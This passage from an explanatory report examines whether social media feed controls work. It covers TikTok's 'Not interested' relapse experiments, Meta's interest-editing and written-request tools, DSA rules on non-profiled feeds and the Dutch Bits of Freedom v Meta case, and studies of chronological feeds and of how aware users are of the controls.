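The last phase tested what happens when an account changes its behaviour. In each run, one of the two tapping accounts kept tapping for another 200 videos, while the other stopped tapping and started watching the topic again. The researchers did the same with the skipping accounts. They counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than the one that kept tapping or skipping.

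| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Tapping prevented relapses better than skipping, with 5 relapses in 15 runs compared with 11. But each comparison used only one account on each side, so a run without a detectable relapse may still have had a small one. The researchers also don't establish why betting came back less often, though TikTok's restrictions on gambling content may be part of the reason.

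Descriptions of the study often leave out that the accounts where rejected topics returned had started watching those topics again. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, an article from the researchers' own university, mentions this when describing the method. But it opens by warning that rejected topics may return "within minutes after stopping", and later says that cooking came back quickly once the accounts "stopped pressing the button". The paper's abstract uses similar language. No account in the experiment stopped tapping but kept skipping the topic, so nobody can tell from these results whether the effect of a tap wears off by itself.

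Whether a relapse is a fault in the system depends on what the person wants. Someone who rejected cooking videos in January and watches ten in March may have changed their mind, and a feed that didn't adapt would be annoying. But someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment, which is when they need the feed to keep following their earlier instruction. Kaplan and colleagues had people like this in mind when they chose the word "relapse".

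TikTok can't reliably use watch time to tell these two people apart. Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, asks in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* what a platform should do when a user's instruction conflicts with their later behaviour. The platform could ask the user, or at least let them say whether "Not interested" applies for this week or for good. Guo and Wei found that few controls state how long their effect lasts.

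Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the TikTok study, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as advertised is a "dark pattern", an interface design that misleads people, and that it violates the DSA. The study only partly supports his argument, because the button usually did reduce the topic, often better than skipping did. A complaint would therefore have to rest on how long and how completely TikTok's wording leads users to expect the button to work. TikTok had not replied to the outlet's request for comment when the article came out.

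### What automated accounts can and cannot show

Two of the three studies relied on automated accounts, and findings from such accounts can be fragile. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat earlier audits of how watching, liking and following shape a TikTok feed. The work took about nine person-months. One audit's published code was incomplete, and the link to another's was broken. TikTok's web pages had changed, and changed again during the study. TikTok banned five of the automated accounts towards the end of the test and fifteen more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit.

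The results they did get contradicted the earlier ones. The original audits had found that following a creator shaped the feed most, but in the new tests, from January and February 2025, watching had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its system in the years between, but the earlier methods also had problems. In some cases the accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the rest.

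Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law, which lets people request the data a company holds about them, to see what TikTok had recorded about their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for non-automated accounts that used TikTok in a web browser. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that liking a video has little effect, when TikTok never registered the likes.

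The results also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. Feeds from accounts in different countries looked very different when the researchers compared the proportion of hashtags their videos had in common, but much of the difference disappeared when they counted any two videos with one matching hashtag as similar.

The cloning study avoids several of these problems. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, where Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok did record likes and follows. The sharp drop in cooking videos is also good evidence that TikTok registered the "Not interested" taps. The researchers ran the accounts at the same time, so changes in what was popular did not distort the comparisons. Instead of matching hashtags, they had ChatGPT classify each video from its description and related text. It agreed with human raters about 94% to 96% of the time but missed roughly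 a fifth of the cooking videos, so their true shares were probably somewhat higher than reported.

Still, 200 videos is a short trial. Mosnar and colleagues found that liking videos on chosen subjects seemed to make those subjects less common at first, and that the pattern reversed only after about 1,000 videos. The missing likes make that result doubtful, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect of a tap measured after 200 videos would be the same after a month.

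The accounts were also much simpler than people. They reacted to only one topic, with perfect consistency, and never developed a new interest. Real users are less persistent, which would weaken the effect of their taps, but many also start watching something else, which might help by giving the system other videos to offer. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to simulated minors on TikTok, also notes that a platform adjusts its recommendations over time, so new accounts may not show how it treats people with a long history.

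For these reasons, the percentages from automated accounts poorly predict what any one person will experience. Tests with these accounts are better at isolating causes. When identical accounts differ only in whether they tap or skip, and their feeds repeatedly diverge, the button is almost certainly responsible. Kaplan and colleagues claim no more than this, and they accept that users who say the button did nothing may be describing their feeds correctly. A statistically significant drop can still leave far more of a topic than the person wanted.

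### Instagram, Facebook and X

Independent tests of these buttons have concentrated on YouTube and TikTok. In 2025 Mosnar and colleagues noted that there were no algorithmic audits of Instagram or of YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. For X, the published ranking weights can't replace measurements of real feeds. Evidence on teenagers' accounts is also thin, since *The DSA's Blind Spot* studied the advertisements shown to simulated minors and did not test feed controls.

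In *CLEAR* (2026), Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta describe a system on Instagram and Facebook that shows people the interests it has inferred and lets them edit the list. When someone removes an interest, the system stores that choice separately from its own guesses and gives it precedence until the user changes it. In principle, watching a few cooking videos would not undo the removal, although it sometimes undid the taps on TikTok. The Meta researchers report that demoting posts similar to a removed interest made the interest less likely to reappear.

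That result comes from the company that built the system, and it concerns edits to a list of interests, so it doesn't show that tapping "see less" on a single post has a lasting effect. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can't tell from reacting to one item what lasting preference the system has inferred, or whether the correction persisted.

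## Do topic lists, written requests and resets give more control?

Someone who taps "Not interested" on a boxing clip may be tired of boxing, of that creator or of blood, and the platform has to guess which. Several newer controls let people name the subject. TikTok has sliders for broad topics, and Instagram shows users a list of the interests it has inferred. Facebook and Threads, Meta's text-based app, accept written requests in ordinary sentences. These tools make it easier to tell a platform what is wrong with a feed, but the companies promise much less about how fully or for how long they will follow an instruction.

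| Control | Announced | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok feed refresh | March 2023 | Asks for a fresh set of recommendations |
| Instagram reset | November 2024 | Clears the current recommendations and starts again |
| TikTok Manage Topics | June 2025 | Moves a slider for each broad topic |
| TikTok smart keyword filters | June 2025 | Lists words to keep out of the feed |
| Instagram Your Algorithm | December 2025 (short videos), June 2026 (main feed) | Edits a list of inferred interests |
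| Threads Dear Algo | February 2026 | Writes a request in a public post |
| Facebook Your Algorithm, written requests | October 2026 | Describes what to show more or less of |

### Sliders, filters and resets

TikTok's Manage Topics covers about a dozen subjects, including food and drink, nature, and pets. Users drag a slider for each one towards "see more" or "see less", according to Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't)*. TikTok's announcement, *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025), says the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". The topics are also broad. There is one slider for sports, so a tennis fan who dislikes boxing can't turn down boxing alone. When the sliders came out, Social Media Today similarly noted that such general categories may not let people rule particular subjects in or out.

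Keyword filters are stricter and more precise. TikTok restricts any video containing a word on the user's list, and since June 2025 it has used AI to catch similar words, such as synonyms. It shows the user which words it has added. At launch, TikTok planned to let people choose among the added words and to double the list's limit to 200 words.

Meta has a comparable tool called Hidden Words. *User Control*, Meta's list of the settings it offers, gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat" or "steak" in the caption or hashtags. Matching words this way would miss a video of a sizzling steak captioned "Friday night" and would hide a post titled "How I gave up steak." Adding synonyms helps catch posts that use other words for the same thing, but not posts whose captions never mention the subject.

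Resets are for people who want to replace the whole feed. During a reset on Instagram, users can choose to review the accounts they follow and unfollow some. Trattner points out that recommendations then start adapting to the user's behaviour again. A person whose habits have not changed could end up with much the same feed as before.

Social Media Today described TikTok's refresh as essentially letting users start their account over. The Mozilla Foundation published a more sceptical explanation, according to which the refresh deletes none of the data TikTok holds about a person, and the app shows new topics for a while before going back to old ones. Neither account measures what happens to a refreshed feed. YouTube's nearest equivalent is turning off and deleting the watch history, which is more drastic.

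The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that platforms let them reset their feeds completely and permanently. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their DSA duties to protect minors. Trattner notes that the DSA's general rules on recommender systems do not require platforms to offer a full reset.

### How a sentence becomes a ranking input

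A recommender represents each person as a list of numbers, and no single number stands for "boxing". The system can place a user close to other people who watch boxing without labelling the interest they share. Until recently, that made it hard to show people what the system had inferred about them. Language models can now name clusters of related posts, as Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained in a June 2026 post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*.

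Instagram's Your Algorithm tool shows users the topics that Meta's AI has drawn from their recent activity. They can delete a topic, add one, or enter something they want to see less of. Changes apply to the main feed, Reels (short videos) and Explore (suggested posts), according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

Written requests have to be translated into something a ranking system can use. Threads users were writing posts that began "Dear Algo" before the feature existed, but the system was not built to treat them as strong signals. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Connor Hayes on Threads' 'Dear Algo' feature, creator strategy* (2026), Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, explained that such a post now produces a tagged request that software can read. The system has to interpret both the request and the posts to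 match them. Hayes says the feature works better than it would have five years ago because language models can recognise what a post is about in much finer detail.

Threads checks each Dear Algo request before applying it. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Hayes says requests are mainly rejected because they ask for something Threads does not allow or recommend, or because there are not yet enough posts on the subject. If Threads accepts the request, the feed should change within minutes, and posts that appear because of it carry a note explaining why. The effect lasts three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests using it to see more posts about a basketball game while it is on, or fewer about a television show the user has not caught up on. People can also repost someone else's request to apply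 it to their own feed.

Facebook users type requests into a chatbot prompt, which affect both the main feed and Reels. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested". This could resolve the ambiguity of the boxing clip by letting the person say that they like boxing but not knockouts. Meta says recommendations respond in real time, "adapting within the same session", in a blog post quoted by Sunil (2026) in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*.

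However, a request that changes the feed quickly may not have a lasting effect. Meta says it combines written instructions with the signals it already has, so later viewing could outweigh a request. In the invented scores used earlier to explain ranking, a fight video had 0.70 and a cooking video 0.50. Suppose the viewer asks for fewer fights, and the system takes 0.25 off every fight video. The fight video drops to 0.45, below the cooking video. If the viewer then watches a few fights to the end, the rise in their predicted viewing adds 0.10, which returns the fight video to first place at 0.55. The request still lowers the fight video's score, but it no longer changes the order. If the system had used the request as a filter, the fight video would have stayed out of the feed however many fights the viewer watched.

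### Wrong labels, public requests and later behaviour

Naming interests creates a new kind of mistake, because the name can be wrong. A journalist testing Instagram's Your Algorithm for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* found that Meta's system had labelled a skiing clip "snowboarding". Someone who removed snowboarding from their list might therefore lose skiing videos, and someone who removed skiing might still see that clip. The user can at least see and correct a label, which isn't possible with a list of numbers.

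Dear Algo requests also have to be public posts. That is harmless for a request about basketball, but a person who wants fewer posts about pregnancy after a miscarriage, or about dieting while recovering from an eating disorder, would have to make that request in front of everyone who can see their profile, and repeat it every three days. Muting words would be more private, though it has the gaps described above.

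A request to see more of something can outlast the three-day limit. Hayes said that if people engage with a lot of the content they asked for, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing it. A request to see less has no obvious way to last longer than three days, because the user has fewer of those posts to react to.

Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. If that person removes the topic, he argues, it should stay removed, even if they later read one related article. He thinks platforms should distinguish between reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. In his view, a mild "show less" could still adapt to behaviour as long as the user knew that it would.

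Some of Meta's tools may already be close to what Trattner wants. In the system that Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta describe, removing an interest works much that way, whereas a written request is only one signal among others. If both descriptions hold for the tools now in use, deleting a topic from the list would be a firmer instruction than a written request. Few users would guess that, since a written request seems more explicit.

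### What users still cannot ask for

When Your Algorithm reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026, it had no option for more posts from accounts the user follows. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, emphasized this omission. Later that month, Mosseri showed prototypes that would make the tool easier to reach, and the most popular comments under the post all asked for the missing option. The Next Web quoted a user who wrote, "WE JUST WANT OUR ALGORITHM TO SHOW THE PPL WE FOLLOW." Instagram would not need a language model to understand this request, though comments on one post may not represent what users in general want.

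Users can't set the main feed to favour everyone they follow over strangers, but they have partial substitutes. They can switch to a separate feed of followed accounts, newest posts first, and they can add accounts to a Favorites list. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* states that posts from favourites also get priority in the main feed.

Mosseri's June post gives a likely reason. He accepts that as software gets better at predicting what people want, "our sense of agency gets smaller", and that the main feed on every major app now mostly shows posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. But he thinks each of these apps would be much less important without such recommendations. Topic controls let users steer the recommendations without reducing their number. Instagram has said it will extend these controls, and Gujarat Samachar's *Instagram is set to launch ‘your algorithm ‘feature* (2026)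 reports that users should eventually be able to prioritise particular people and moods.

The tool doesn't cover advertising either. Engadget's journalist found no way to ask for fewer ads. TikTok's topic sliders and Facebook's written requests don't guarantee that a subject will disappear, so a person trying to avoid gambling has to rely on keyword filters.

### Who has tested these tools?

Most of what is known about whether these controls work comes from the companies that make them. Hayes, who runs the product, says he used Dear Algo to block all posts about the NFL, the American football league, for three days and that it worked cleanly, but he was describing one request on one account. Meta's statement that Facebook's recommendations change within a session is more specific, and anyone with an account could check it, but it is about speed, not how much of the unwanted material goes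 away.

An Engadget reporter added snowboarding to Your Algorithm and was surprised by how quickly the feed seemed to adjust. This is outside confirmation that the control does something, but weak evidence of how much, because the reporter had no second account for comparison and may have watched the new snowboarding videos, which would have brought in more of them anyway.

Independent audits of topic sliders, written requests and resets are missing. The large tests on YouTube and TikTok instead examined feedback on single posts and the watch history. In November 2026, Trattner called testing corrections over time "the next step". He wants to know whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline.

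The cloning method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok would suit these questions. Researchers could clone an account that has watched a lot of boxing and move the sports slider down on one copy, without changing what either copy watches. Running both accounts for a month would show whether any difference lasted, and playing a few boxing videos on both halfway through would show whether behaviour overrides the setting.

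### What happens when people describe the feed they want

Even a system that followed every instruction perfectly would depend on people knowing what to ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a major obstacle, which they call the articulation gap. For example, people who ask for a feed of light-hearted humour rarely say how much sarcasm they can stand, and may not have thought about it until a sarcastic post appears. Popowski and colleagues connect the gap to two findings from psychology. People tend to believe they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and they plan for the best case and overlook what could go wrong.

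They tested a remedy on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. It already has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. The remedy was an interview by a language model, which asked what the person wanted the feed for, then which topics belonged in it, and finally which qualities made a post useful or unwelcome. The model also suggested examples and raised cases the person had not mentioned.

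All 400 participants first wrote a description of their ideal feed on their own. They were then randomly assigned either to the interview or to revise the description without help, following instructions similar to the interviewer's. The system used each description to select and rank real Bluesky posts, and participants compared the new feed with the one from their first description.

Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the old one and 23% were neutral. They also rated more of the new feed's posts as wanted and fewer as unwanted. People who revised their descriptions without an interview were split almost evenly, so the improvement seems to have come from the interview questions and not just from a second try. It was largest for people whose first descriptions had left out their more specific or unusual preferences. The interviews did not significantly increase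 frustration or mental effort.

This is a moderate success. More than half of the interviewed participants did not prefer the new feed, even after a conversation designed to find out what they wanted. The more worrying result for the commercial tools is that people could easily improve on their first descriptions once someone questioned them. Meta's own example of a Dear Algo request is "show me more posts about podcasts", which leaves open whether the person wants reviews, clips, interviews with hosts or advice on making one. The system could follow that request exactly and still produce a disappointing feed.

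The experiment compared one written description with another, so it didn't test whether either would beat a feed based on behaviour. The case for written requests is that they give the platform some direct information about what people enjoy, whereas engagement and viewing time are only proxies for it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute has pointed out. For example, a user can write that they watched a video out of fear, which the platform can't learn from viewing time.

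But a stated wish is not always the better guide, because people describe the feed they think they want, and someone who asks for serious news may scroll past all of it. Popowski and colleagues accept that preferences often become clear only when a person sees a post they feel strongly about and has to revise what they asked for. If so, a written request is most useful next to the post that prompted it. Facebook's follow-up questions already appear there, and one of Instagram's prototypes would bring up Your Algorithm when the user swipes up on a reel, though Mosseri warned that some of these designs "might not work".

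## What happens when users switch personalised ranking off?

Users can try to improve a platform's guesses about what they want by tapping "see less" or writing a request, or they can turn personalised ranking off. Their feed then usually shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first, although some platforms substitute something else. Switching off personalised ranking is the strongest immediate action available on most platforms, and the largest platforms have to offer this option in the European Union.

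### What the DSA requires

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms in general to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The explanation must cover at least the criteria that matter most in choosing what people see, and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to choose one and change it at any time. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, describes these as duties of transparency and accessibility. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the ranked posts appear.

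Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests and behaviour. A platform with separate recommender systems for its main feed and its short videos must therefore offer such an option for both. But the article doesn't specify what should replace the profiled feed, and platforms can keep profiling as the default.

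Platforms have filled that gap in different ways, so what users get from the same legal right depends on the platform. Facebook and Instagram have had a chronological feed since March 2022. X has a "Following" tab, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, next to the default "For you" tab. TikTok users in the EU can turn personalisation off, and the "For You" feed then shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. On YouTube, the closest equivalent is turning off and deleting the watch history, which leaves the home page almost empty.

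### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In September 2025, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta on behalf of Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands. Its published extract from the summons, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), describes how users could find the chronological option at the time. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that other feeds existed. The iPhone app had a small "v" next to "For you". On Facebook, users had to go to a separate settings menu.

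When users who had found the chronological feed closed and reopened either app, it went back to the profiled feed. They also had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages or see their notifications. Reels and the comments under posts reset in the same way.

Bits of Freedom wanted Meta to remember each user's choice and to offer the non-profiled feed in clear, clickable text. It also asked for a "Profiled" label above every profiled feed, a pop-up explaining the options when the app opened, and more information about how much each ranking parameter counts. It argued that Meta could make the changes in two weeks, because X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already saved such settings and Instagram's website showed the option openly.

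The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. According to the court's reasoning, quoted in *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), users had to select the non-profiled feed deliberately, so Meta could not plausibly treat a move to another part of the app as a decision to undo that selection. The court held that making people choose again every time "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users’ autonomy".

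The court gave Meta two weeks to carry out two orders:

- Keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when they visit other sections or close and reopen the app or website.
- Make that choice directly and easily accessible on the Instagram home page for Android, on the Facebook home page, and in Reels on both platforms.

Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €250,000 a day, up to €100 million. According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, the court refused to order the labels, pop-ups and extra information about parameters in this fast-track procedure. As a result, Article 27's duty to explain was tested much less than its duty to offer a choice.

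Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch parliamentary elections of 29 October, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that Meta had no intention of complying. That may be too harsh, since lawyers often make inconsistent arguments, but if the court had accepted both, its order would have lapsed before it had any effect.

Meta appealed and asked for more time. In October 2025, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted that the changes affected the core of both systems and needed testing, as well as approval from Apple and Google. The day before the election, it suspended the orders until 31 December. Dutch users therefore had the old interface throughout the campaign, even though the election had been a main reason for the urgent procedure.

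Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users were not due to get them until mid-March because Meta was still looking for bugs. In this appeal, Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the DSA, although it said it would contest this in full proceedings. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at €100,000 a day.

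The appeal judges rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small "v" on Instagram was too obscure, because they thought users would recognise it as a dropdown menu. They did not rule on features missing from the chronological version, because Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order about them.

Checking whether Meta had obeyed the orders was difficult. Bits of Freedom tested the apps for months, as it describes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"). Meta rolled the changes out in stages and often showed different users different versions of a screen, so the testers couldn't easily tell a bug from a trial or a breach. In August 2026 they concluded that Meta now seemed to comply with every order. Their conclusion carries some weight because Bits of Freedom is Meta's opponent, though the two sides still disagree about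 whether Meta complied on time.

Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law but not reassess the facts. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could bring back the version used in the rest of the EU. Meta says the European Commission and other European-level regulators should decide the question. The Commission has not issued an official interpretation of what "directly and easily accessible" requires.

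### How many people switch?

The best available figure on how many people use a chronological feed comes from X. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked active American users in July 2023 which feed they used. Of the 4,965 people in the main sample, 24% used the chronological feed and 76% used the default algorithmic one.

That is a substantial minority, but it probably isn't a good guide to other platforms. X put the two feeds in neighbouring tabs, whereas Facebook had its option in a settings menu. The study left out people who used X less than several times a month. Those on the chronological feed used X more often and were more likely to have a college education (63% compared with 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% compared with 68%). People following breaking news have a reason to want the newest posts first.

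No comparable public figures seem to exist for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research that would cover how often users switch to a recommender that doesn't use profiling. Meta could test the effect of the Dutch changes by comparing how many people used the chronological feed before and after January 2026.

### What people see after switching

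*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, which was run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram consented to take part. For three months, a randomly assigned group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

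*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the researchers' announcement, gives the average share of each kind of content and how much it changed. The last column is approximate because it applies the change to that average.

| Content | Average share of feed | Change in chronological feed | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
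| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease | about the same |

Facebook users who switched personalised ranking off would have seen fewer insults, but more politics and more posts from unreliable sources. The ranking had evidently been limiting the reach of some untrustworthy posts as well as promoting some nasty ones.

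On X the effect on political content was the opposite. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. Political posts made up 47% of the chronological feed and 50% of the algorithmic one. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations supplied 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one, while entertainment accounts supplied 42% of the chronological feed and 52% of the algorithmic one. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had more likes, averaging about 13,200 compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

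These results can't be combined into one general effect of switching off personalised ranking, because what a chronological feed shows depends on whom a person follows, and the comparison depends on how the platform ranked posts at the time. The Facebook and Instagram results also date from 2020. Strangers' posts now dominate Instagram's main feed, so switching to followed accounts alone would probably change much more today than reordering did then.

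### Time spent and satisfaction

People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when the newest posts came first. Participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time per day than the average US monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the group with the usual ranking (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79).

A drop of that size gives Meta a commercial reason to make the option inconvenient. When Bits of Freedom (2025) won its case, it said that Meta wants people on the feed where it can show the most ads based on their interests and behaviour. The same drop could benefit someone who feels they scroll too much. In July 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations contribute to compulsive use.

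The X experiment found a smaller effect. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered a combined measure of engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Switching the other way produced a statistically significant increase of 0.14 standard deviations. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the effects on people who did switch may have been slightly larger.

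*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate the effects of a chronological feed. It found that engagement would fall on average but rise in about a third of the months examined. Users' attention would spread more evenly over the accounts they already followed instead of concentrating on those that similar users favoured. This may matter more than total engagement to someone who feels that a few popular accounts crowd out their friends.

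These results don't show whether people liked the feed better. They may have spent less time on it because they were bored, or because they saw what they came for and left. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, but a question about life satisfaction is an imprecise measure of whether someone enjoys their feed. People who had to switch were only slightly more likely to drop out of the study than those who didn't (22.7% compared with 20.9%), so few seem to have disliked the other feed enough to quit, though they were being paid to use it.

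*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) gave each participant one week of X's algorithmic timeline and one week of the chronological one, in varying order. It found that people's behaviour and their perceptions responded differently to the change. If users barely notice a difference in what they are shown, their stated preference for one feed may be weak evidence of what either one contains.

### Is this real control?

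Users can predict and check the effect of switching off personalised ranking more easily than the effect of tapping "Not interested". They don't have to guess how much one signal changes a post's ranking score, because a chronological feed doesn't use the score. If a post appears out of order or comes from an account they don't follow, they can see that something is wrong. The 19-year-old whose Instagram feed filled with fights was getting them as recommendations, so a feed limited to accounts he followed would have kept out nearly all of them.

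The choice of feed can also affect users' political views, perhaps without their noticing. Gauthier and colleagues moved some chronological-feed users on X to the algorithmic feed. Those users' views on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction compared with those of users who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching ranking off later did not undo that influence. People who left the algorithmic feed showed no comparable change in their views, and Guess and colleagues likewise found no significant change in political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. This is probably partly because people still follow the accounts they added while ranking was on, unless they unfollow them by hand. Participants newly exposed to X's algorithm began following more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative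 accounts than those of people who had never switched. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in other ways.

The main objection to the switch is that it is all or nothing. A user might like Instagram's recommended cooking videos but not want fight videos, and the chronological feed removes both. If a friend who mostly posts about their children sometimes shares a boxing clip, it still appears, and the user can only put up with it or mute the friend. "See less" doesn't help much, since it lowers a score that the chronological feed ignores.

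The volume of posts is also a problem. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that Facebook's pool of available posts only makes sense with ranking. People have joined groups and followed pages over many years, expecting to see only a small fraction of the posts. In a chronological feed, a busy group can bury a sister's wedding photographs. Someone who has carefully chosen 60 accounts to follow will benefit a lot from the switch, but someone with 2,000 old follows may give up within a day.

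On balance, the switch gives users control over whether a platform's predictions choose their posts, but much less control over which posts they see. Its usefulness depends on what replaces the personalised feed. A feed of accounts the user chose still reflects their own decisions, but TikTok shows popular videos, which reflect other people's. A TikTok user who turns personalisation off therefore gains privacy from the ranking system but not much say over what they see.

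Many people would benefit from a middle option that shows only the accounts they follow, with the ones they care about most near the top. Instagram users have asked Mosseri for something close to this, but Article 38 doesn't require the company to build it, because ranking those accounts by predicted interest would itself be profiling.

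## Do people find these controls, use them and feel in control?

Even a control as predictable as a chronological feed helps only people who know it exists and choose to use it. Those people may also misjudge its effect, because they never see the feed they would have had without it. Researchers therefore need to measure awareness, use, perceived effect and actual effect separately. They have done this for YouTube's feedback buttons, and the results don't fully agree.

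### Who knows about the buttons?

Alongside their audit of YouTube, Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used the site. They showed screenshots of four controls and asked whether people had known about each one. People who knew about a control and had received unwanted recommendations said whether they had used the control to get rid of those recommendations. Those who had used it rated how well it worked, from 1 to 5.

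The table gives the answers of the 274 people, out of the 300, who passed the attention checks, weighted to match the age and gender of American adults who use YouTube. The last two columns show how much each control reduced unwanted recommendations in the audit's homepage test and in Mozilla's experiment.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it, if they knew it | Rating out of 5 | Reduction in audit | Reduction in Mozilla's experiment |
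|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.10 | 49% | 43% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.76 | 77% | 29% |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.42 | 88% | 11% |
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.52 | 30% to 45% | 12% |

About 44% of people did not know that "Not interested" existed. Of those who did, 82.8% had used it against unwanted recommendations, so not knowing about the button seems to be a bigger obstacle than not wanting to use it. "Don't recommend channel" had the highest rating, but almost two-thirds of people did not know about it. If awareness was the same among people who had received unwanted recommendations, about 46% of them had used "Not interested" against those recommendations at least once, and 28% had blocked a channel at least once.

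Liu and colleagues point out that people rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", the reverse of the order in the audit. But the ratings fit Mozilla's experiment quite well, probably because survey respondents, like Mozilla's volunteers, used the buttons only occasionally. People also notice more easily that a channel has gone than that a topic has become rarer. Only 48 people rated watch history deletion, so its rank is uncertain.

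The awareness figures may be too high, because the survey asked only about controls that exist. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) asked 75 people whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed, 11 of which the researchers had made up. The average person got 23 right, one fewer than they would have got by saying that every setting existed. About half (51%) did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident but no more accurate.

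The same researchers watched 36 people look for six settings on Facebook's website. Everyone struggled with at least one. Many scanned the page for a word that wasn't there. For example, people who wanted to silence private messages looked for "sound" or "messages", but Facebook had put that setting under "Browser". The sessions took place in 2019, and Facebook has changed its menus since then.

People also don't reliably remember using a control. When the researchers went through the participants' settings with them, one participant was surprised to find they had unfollowed their mother.

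### Do people notice a difference?

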